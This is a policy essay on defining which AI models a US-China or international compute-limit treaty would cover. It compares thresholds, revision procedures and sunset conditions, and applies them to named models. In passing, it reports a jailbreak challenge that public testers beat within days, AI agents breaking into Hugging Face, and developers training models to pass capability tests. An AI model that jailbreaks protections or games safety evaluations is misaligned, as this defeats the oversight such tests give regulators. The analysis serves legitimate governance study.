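| EU delegated act, after adoption | 3 to 6 months | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| EU amending law of 2026 | 8 months | 2.1 times |
| Montreal adjustment | At least 12 months | At least 3 times |
| California, from recommendation to new law | 12 months | 3 times |
| Chemical weapons lists, Novichok case | 20 months | 6 times |
| Kigali Amendment, from adoption to taking effect | 26 months | 11 times |

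States could instead write the expected fall into the treaty, with the limit dropping to a third of its previous level each January unless they decide otherwise. If the true fall turned out to be 5.3-fold a year, the scheduled limit would be about 3 times too high after two years, compared with 28 times for a fixed limit. If it was 1.8-fold, the scheduled limit would be nearly 3 times too low after two years. Ansari notes that the AI Act has no such formula. The parties would still need to correct the schedule occasionally, but the errors would be smaller.

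### Speed and consent

Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that experts revise the threshold every couple of months, which would keep it within about 20 per cent of the right figure. They also cite a draft treaty under which the states themselves would meet at least once a year in Geneva.

Frequent changes to the definition by experts would be hard on companies and governments. A company could plan a billion-dollar training run below the threshold, then find that experts had lowered the threshold to cover it before the run finished. A government would have to enforce limits it had never accepted, perhaps on the advice of institutes that answer to its rivals. California's legislature wouldn't let even the state's own Attorney General change the definition, so countries are unlikely to give that power freely to foreigners.

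Majority voting eases this problem for the Montreal Protocol, which has nearly 200 parties, but it can't help an agreement between only the United States and China, because any change without both parties' consent would be one side's decision. They could still save time by choosing in advance what happens when they don't agree. For example, they could schedule reductions in the limit that would continue until both governments voted to stop them.

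Governments could also let a joint group of experts move the threshold within a range, for instance between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the experts started at the top and cut the threshold to a third of its level each year, they would reach the bottom after about 25 months, and governments would then have to approve a new range. The experts could also settle counting rules, such as how to treat generated data. Governments would still make the decisions with the most serious consequences for them, including what a developer may not do above the threshold and whether armies are exempt.

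### When should a limit be relaxed?

A state may also refuse to sign because it can't see how a limit would end. Finke studied this problem for a cap on training compute that NATO members and China have signed. None of the earlier treaties he surveyed sets out conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled, and they mainly deal with states that want to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending the limit by how accurately they track the danger, how much sovereignty they leave to states, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully, in that order of importance. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it is unrelated to safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to restart at full speed. A period without serious AI accidents seems more relevant, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident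 on purpose, and a lack of accidents under the limit is weak evidence about what would happen without it.

Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limit, but it is difficult to turn into a test. In one experiment that Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Relaxing the limit after the first result would have been premature.

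He therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This favours whichever state wants to be free of the cap, since it only has to withhold its agreement and wait. A rule that kept the cap in force until the parties agreed on conditions would favour cautious states, but fewer states would probably sign.

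Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about four months. The ABM Treaty had a similar clause with six months' notice, which the United States used to leave in 2002. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took five times as long as Finke's notice period to add the Novichok agents to their lists. If changing an AI agreement's definition took that long, a state that thought the definition was out of date would find it much quicker to leave than to get it changed.

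## Which countries and companies does each definition restrain?

Suppose that in December 2026 states had to choose one of six rules for an agreement. The first three would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of compute: 10^24 FLOP (the level at which MIRI's draft bans training), 10^25 FLOP (the EU's threshold) or 10^26 FLOP (the figure in California's law). The fourth would also use 10^26 FLOP but cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fifth would cover every general-purpose model that is at most a year behind the best one, and the sixth would cover every model on the market except those whose weights the public can download.

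### Applying the rules to six systems

OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra but does not release the weights. It has not published the model's training compute, but its president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. The chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, a chip that performs up to about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 B200s would pass 10^25 FLOP in 31 hours and 10^26 in about 13 days. Flagship training runs usually last much longer than two weeks, so Astra is almost certainly above 10^25 and very probably above 10^26.

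*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) supports that estimate. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so a site that can complete 20 such runs in a month can perform more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Astra's place in OpenAI's product line is weaker evidence, because newer models don't always use more training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less than GPT-4.5.

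DeepSeek published enough about V4 Pro for anyone to do the calculation. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This figure is 3 per cent below the EU threshold, but it covers only the main training run. DeepSeek then trained specialist versions for different fields and distilled them into a single model. If that work took more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the cumulative total is above 10^25, but outsiders have no figure for it.

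DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro solved 80.6 per cent of the problems in one software repair test, against 80.8 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, though it did worse on some broader tests. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so V4 Pro was probably still just under a year behind the best model in December. V4 Pro's MIT licence lets anyone use and modify the weights.

The French company Mistral AI also publishes weights but discloses less about training. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* claims that the October 2026 model is the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, finance and manufacturing. The claim makes no comparison with closed models. The model's training compute doesn't seem to be public. The European Open Source AI Index found no information about the training data of the model's predecessor, Large 3, so outsiders couldn't apply the formula to that model either.

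A small distilled model falls well below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model with a billion parameters, trained partly by distillation. It would need 167 trillion tokens to reach the limit, five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a somewhat larger model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token and trained on about 18 trillion tokens. Its training took 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the limit.

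The research prototype that carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face represents models that developers do not release. It is similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI has given no compute figure for it, and nobody outside the company can test it.

Military models can be far smaller. Gupta and Reddie report in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, on computers roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 chip. By the same rough formula, a model with 10 million parameters would have to process 17,000 trillion pieces of data to reach 10^24 FLOP.

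In the table, "probably" means that published facts point one way without settling the matter, and "unknown" means that outsiders cannot apply the rule.

| System | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Within a year of the best model | On the market, open weights exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
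| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Covered | Unknown | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Mistral Large 4 | Probably covered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered |
| Limite 1B | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if closed |
| OpenAI's internal prototype | Probably covered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not covered |
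| Small military model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The results would be slightly different for Kimi K3, the other leading Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot AI lists 104 billion active parameters on the model's page but doesn't give the number of training tokens. Training K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after 160 trillion. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, training would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

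K3 clearly falls within a year of the best model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) found that K3 was very near the frontier when it came out in July. It ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one test of office work, and only Claude Fable 5 did better on another. An exemption for downloadable weights would cover K3, but one that copied the EU's licence conditions very likely would not.

### Who would be bound

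A limit of 10^24 FLOP would affect almost every country that builds its own large model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a plan to train the South Korean model for about 70 days on 512 B200 chips. At 40 per cent of the chips' 16-bit speed, that is about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft would have prohibited both this training run and OpenAI's run for Astra, which used some 200 times as many chips.

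A limit of 10^25 FLOP would not affect A.X K2, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro would be very close to the limit. If DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro on 30 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, the main run would have taken 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving more room under the limit for later training. A developer that knew the limit in advance would probably plan this way.

A cap at 10^26 would bind American companies first. None of the Chinese models here is known to have come close, and a shortage of computing power makes it harder for Chinese developers to reach it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of that of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger more than a year. China could therefore accept the cap without giving up much immediately, while the United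 States would have to restrain companies that have already passed it.

Adding the revenue condition changes none of the results in the table. OpenAI earns far more than $500 million a year, and DeepSeek is outside the rule because of its compute, whatever it earns. The condition would exempt only developers with low revenue, such as start-ups and government laboratories.

Of the six definitions, only the one-year rule would clearly cover the leading developers in both countries without also covering dozens of ordinary models. It is also the only one that would cover a Chinese developer that matched American models with much less compute.

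The market rule has the most uneven effect. It would bind OpenAI and Anthropic, while DeepSeek and Mistral AI could avoid it by publishing their models' weights. It would also bind Alibaba for its newest Qwen model, because Alibaba has not released the weights. The rule would not cover OpenAI's prototype, because OpenAI never offered it to anyone.

Companies that publish the most about their training are the easiest to hold to a compute limit. Anyone can work out that V4 Pro's main run stayed below 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders have to estimate Astra's compute from remarks about the number of chips, and they have even less information about Mistral Large 4. A treaty with a compute threshold therefore has to require disclosure, or it will give developers a reason to stop publishing technical reports.

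An agreement between only the United States and China would also leave developers in other countries unrestrained. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone. They expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused. That is enough time to negotiate with countries such as France or South Korea, but they would eventually have to join.

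### What governments want

Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States was the world leader in "superintelligence". He added that "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to the text of the speech in The Daily Jagran (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he took a similar position at the September summit in Washington, arguing for unfettered development to keep America's edge.

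The American lead is mainly in closed models trained with a great deal of compute. A government that wanted only to protect this lead would oppose limits on training and favour limits on publishing weights, which would have little effect on OpenAI and Anthropic. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

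Washington has not followed that logic, though, since its voluntary tests reportedly exempt open-weight models, and some powerful American companies want that exemption. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, counts 25 initial signatories of the July letter on open models, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, and says that they urged Congress not to impose restrictions prematurely. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when models are widely used, no matter who made the weights. American companies do not all share the same commercial interest in the definition.

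China's leaders present open models as something they can offer other countries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi urged countries to use the opportunities of open-source AI and promised to help developing nations build their abilities. The Daily Jagran reports that he warned unequal access could create "new historical injustices". At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the group, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

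A ban on publishing capable weights would undermine these offers. China also objects to American export controls on chips, so it has a reason to distrust any definition whose enforcement depends on tracking chips. But the Chinese government does not want every model to leave the country, and the export rules it proposed in October would let it hold back the largest ones. Xi also said in Washington that AI must always remain under human control.

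Scientific papers give some idea of how much influence open weights have brought. Dunivin found that 44 per cent of papers using a single model family in the first half of 2026 used an open-weight one, and Chinese families made up 60.5 per cent of that use. Meta's Llama had fallen from 12 per cent of the papers a year earlier to 8.6 per cent, and Mistral accounted for 0.8 per cent.

Those totals overstate China's reach abroad, because many of the papers came from Chinese institutions. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, against 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. Researchers in the second group used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones. Governments and banks may also choose differently from researchers. Still, 9.2 per cent is a significant share,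 and a rule against open weights would put that use at risk.

*The European Union.* Article 1 of the AI Act lists the law's purposes as improving the Union's internal market, promoting trustworthy AI, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. Most of the leading models come from outside the Union, and a rule that applies on entry to its market lets it set conditions for companies it couldn't otherwise regulate. The Union also has its own developer, Mistral, to consider. A 10^25 threshold might or might not cover Mistral Large 4, but a broad exemption for open weights would clearly spare it. The Act's exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so the Union has so far chosen not to protect its own open-weight developers completely.

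*Countries that mainly use others' models.* India is one of the largest users of AI but struggles to get access to the most powerful models, according to The Daily Jagran. In 2024, India set aside 103.7 billion rupees (just over $1 billion) for its national AI programme. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. India supports global cooperation but prefers flexible governance to strict, uniform rules.

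The compute thresholds probably wouldn't bind countries that build no large models, but they would still affect them. If the United States and China stopped publishing capable weights, companies in such countries would have to buy access from a foreign service that could cut them off. Open weights are also often cheap to use through a provider. Mistral AI charges $0.70 per million input tokens for Large 4, though Moonshot charges $3 for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* notes that it did not price the model as a discount alternative. Countries without large models of their own therefore have a strong reason to insist on an exemption for open weights, or on guaranteed access in exchange for giving up that exemption. They also bear some of the risk if a published model turns out to be dangerous, and may have fewer experts to deal with an attack.

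### Did commercial interests fix attention on compute?

Gupta and Reddie, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that American policy rests on the mistaken belief that a system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it, and that restricting compute is therefore enough to prevent misuse. They call this belief the LLM (large language model) Mirage.

According to one account, research on scaling first made compute look like the decisive factor in AI progress. Officials then based their rules on it because they could count chips, license their export and inspect data centres, while nobody had defined the harm they were trying to prevent. Once the rules covered infrastructure, the companies that owned it gained influence over what officials measured, and debates about security became debates about competitiveness.

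Their main evidence is that the United States loosened the controls. The Commerce Department announced, within four months of issuing the AI Diffusion Framework, that it would drop it. The department cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss the dangerous uses that the rule was meant to prevent. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

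This is good evidence that commercial interests weakened limits based on compute, but not that they led to the choice of compute as the measure. The government cited the burden on industry when it removed the compute thresholds, which would be odd if large companies had wanted them to protect their position. The chip sales are also a poor test, since they concern who may buy hardware, not which models count as frontier.

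OpenAI and Microsoft both suggested compute thresholds to governments in 2023, which is better evidence for the claim. But OpenAI offered capability as an alternative, and many researchers with no commercial interest preferred compute because officials can measure it. Commercial interests probably helped compute thresholds gain support, but the convenience of measuring compute explains more of their success.

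Gupta and Reddie's criticism of what compute thresholds miss is much stronger. No rule in the table covers the small models that Ukraine uses. Gupta and Reddie also describe a Chinese-made collection of images for training software to find radar and missile equipment on US and allied destroyers. That task doesn't need a frontier model either. But they don't claim that compute is irrelevant. Biden's order set its threshold with biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control in mind, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were large models.

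They would define AI weaponization by intention or ability. A system would count if someone deliberately used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", or if it had the immediate ability to do so. A system that made such effects substantially easier would also count. This definition would cover the Ukrainian model and a large model that finds unknown software flaws, whatever its developer intended.

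Gupta and Reddie's definition would be far too broad as the scope clause of a treaty, because they apply "asymmetric advantage" to intelligence analysis and logistics, which armies would hardly agree to restrict. They propose using live tests of dangerous abilities, run independently of the companies, to set the thresholds. That would help a national regulator, but two rival states would still have to agree on the tests. Gupta and Reddie also acknowledge that developers can train models to do well on the tests and that companies can influence what the tests measure.

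### Does the balance of power decide everything anyway?

A sceptic could agree with all of this and still say that the choice between definitions hardly matters, because states sign only what they are already willing to accept. On this view, a definition only records the bargain, and a powerful state that changes its mind will change the definition or leave the agreement.

Recent events support the sceptic. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was clear, but Trump revoked it on his first day in office. On the day of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", an objection that better drafting could not answer. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet and that the treaty would give up the American lead. They would put the United States and China in charge of it because those two countries' participation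 matters most.

Wording can't make an unwilling state sign. China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons was detailed, but it would have required China to give up almost nothing. However, the older treaties show that a state's willingness to sign rarely determines exactly what it will give up. Britain would also have supported a ban on cluster munitions under a looser definition, but the final wording required it to give up the M85.

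Wording can also matter years later, when a government wants to act differently from what it agreed. The ABM Treaty had a clear rule on early-warning radars, which gave the United States a specific complaint to press when the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk anyway. Soviet leaders agreed to take it down in 1989, though by then they had other reasons to seek better relations. The United States had no such complaint about the SS-19 missile, because the 1972 agreement did not define a "heavy" missile.

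Political will also changes faster than negotiators can write definitions. Trump was resisting limits on AI on 24 September, and eight weeks later, on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails" with China. The United States and the Soviet Union took seven years to agree on what a heavy missile was. Scher and colleagues argue for drafting now for this reason, so that a text is ready when leaders want one. Their own draft may never be used, but if negotiators wait for leaders' support before they start defining terms, the leaders may have lost interest by the time they finish.
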